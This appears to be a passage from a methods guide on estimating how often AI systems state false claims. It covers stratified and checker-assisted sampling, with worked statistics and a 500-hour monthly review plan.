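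OpenAI has since released much better models, but it has tested them mainly on prompts chosen to be hard. Its August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares two models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported an error, and was less likely to repeat that error.

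These results are good evidence that the models have improved, but OpenAI warns that the rates on such prompts do not reflect ordinary use. Taking 60% off GPT-5.2's 0.8% would be wrong, because the baseline model and the prompts are different.

Error rates are higher for some kinds of claim. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download. The share of packages they mentioned that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues found 3.59% for the best model of 2024, so the best rate had not improved. The new study could check nearly 40,000 outputs from each model because software can look up package names without anyone reading the outputs.

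The ranking depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names, but as a share of all outputs its rate was the lowest of the five, at 2.15%. It declined 31.5% of the prompts, and a refusal contains no invented packages. Comparing error rates therefore requires knowing whether they are per claim, per answer or per question, and how refusals were counted.

It is reasonable to allow for anything between 0.5% and 5% in a first plan, and to recalculate the sample size after the first month.

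### Sampling by risk and importance

A plain random sample spends most of its hours on claims that are both likely to be true and harmless if false. A team can instead divide the claims into groups and check more of those that matter. It then has to weight the results, or the overall rate will be wrong:

overall rate = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

where W is each group's share of all claims and p the error rate that raters find in it.

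Suppose that 5% of a system's claims concern medicine, law or money, and that 5% of those are false, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 1.2%. The table compares two ways to check 2,000 claims.

| | Random sample | 1,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes claims checked | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the raters see | 24 | 60 |
| Margin for the high-stakes rate | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
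| Margin for the overall rate | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

The second method measures the dangerous group three times as precisely and loses little precision elsewhere. But a team that forgot to apply the weights would wrongly report an error rate of 3%.

If only the overall rate matters, each group's share of the sample should be proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)). In this example, that means about 200 high-stakes claims and 1,800 others, which is quite close to what a random sample would contain.

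A team that wants to catch errors before they do harm can apply the rule for when a check is worth a reader's time, starting with the claims where a check prevents the most expected harm per minute. More important claims are not necessarily more likely to be false. In the Japanese collection, 14.5% of the claims that directly answered the question were false, compared with 13.8% of the supplementary ones. Checking the direct answers first would have found errors at about the same rate, but those errors would have mattered more to the person asking.

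Huang and colleagues used both criteria to choose sentences, so the share they found unsupported is not an estimate of how often research reports are wrong. To estimate that, they would have needed to record each sentence's chance of selection and weight the sentence by one divided by that chance. Every group of claims should have some chance of selection, since unexpected errors are often in the claims that look safe.

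### Few human verdicts and many automatic ones

Automatic verdicts provide another way to divide the claims. Suppose that a checker judges 100,000 claims and rejects some of them. People then check a random sample of the claims it rejected and another of the claims it approved. If a is the share it rejected,

error rate = a × (share of rejected claims that people find false) + (1 − a) × (share of approved claims that people find false)

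The checker's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because people measure them in both groups. A better checker just reduces the number of human verdicts needed.

In this example, 2% of claims are false, and the checker rejects 80% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. It rejects 3.6% of all claims, and slightly less than half of those are false. Among the claims it approves, 0.4% are false. To estimate the overall error rate to within half a percentage point, people need to check about 980 claims if they divide them optimally between the two groups, with roughly 220 from the rejected claims and 760 from the approved ones. Without the checker, they would need to check 3,012. If the checker rejected 10% of true claims instead of 2%, they would need to check about 1,500, which is still about half as many as without it.

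The obvious alternative is to take the checker's overall rate and subtract its average mistake in one random sample of 3,012 claims. With the better checker, this gives a slightly wider margin of error than ignoring the checker, because its verdicts differ from people's on 2.4% of claims, which is more than the error rate being estimated.

The 760 approved claims contain only about three errors, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The method also misses any mistakes that people and the checker share.

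### A monthly plan for 500 hours

The service in the earlier example gives a million answers a day, which contain 339 million claims in a 30-day month. Suppose a team has 500 person-hours a month to check them. At the prices in the Japanese and DeepFact projects, 450 hours of raters' time and 50 hours of specialists' time would cost about 24,000 dollars. An automatic checker first judges all the claims in 10,000 random answers, which adds 700 dollars at the seven cents per answer that Zhao and colleagues paid for theirs.

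| Work | Claims | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample: 270 claims the checker rejected and 930 it approved | 1,200 | 5 | 100 |
| Random sample of medical, legal and financial claims | 1,200 | 5 | 100 |
| Hidden test claims, half of them false | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Second check of the claims that raters reject | Up to 250 | 12 | 50 |
| Specialists' checks of claims that raters could not decide | 120 | 25 | 50 |
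| Error reports from users | 1,200 | 5 | 100 |
| Training, guidelines and disputes | | | 50 |
| Total | | | 500 |

Raters take one claim from each answer, so the team can treat the claims as independent. If 29% are undecidable, as in the Japanese collection, each sample yields about 850 verdicts. That leaves about 700 undecided claims across the samples, and specialists check a random 120 of these to see whether they are false more often than the decided ones.

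Suppose the automatic checker is the better one described above and the hidden tests show that raters catch 80% of false claims. After the second check, the team finds that 36% of the claims the checker rejected are false, and 0.33% of those it approved. The error rate is then

(3.56% × 36% + 96.44% × 0.33%) ÷ 0.8 = 2.0%

with a margin of about 0.6 points. For the high-stakes sample, where the team has only the raters' verdicts, a rate of 2% would have a margin of about 1.1 points. The hidden tests measure the 80% to within 4.5 points, which adds little to either margin. They measure the share of true claims that raters reject to within about 2.5 points, if that share is near 5%. This is too rough for the correction formula, which is why the plan pays for second checks.

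User reports get a fifth of the hours because they can reveal repeated mistakes, but they stay out of both rates.

A margin of 0.6 points is small enough to detect a doubling of the error rate from one month to the next, but not a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Combining three months of data narrows the margin to about 0.35 points, provided the system has not changed over that period. The plan also gives little information about very rare errors. If raters found no dangerous drug doses in their 850 high-stakes verdicts, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors below about 0.4% of that group, after allowing for the ones raters miss.

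Another 500 hours spent in the same way would shrink the margin of error for the general sample only from 0.6 to about 0.4 percentage points. If raters instead used those hours to check more of the claims that the automatic checker had rejected, they would confirm about 900 more as false, and the developers could use these to find out what goes wrong. If 2% of all the system's claims are false, it would make nearly seven million false claims in the same month.
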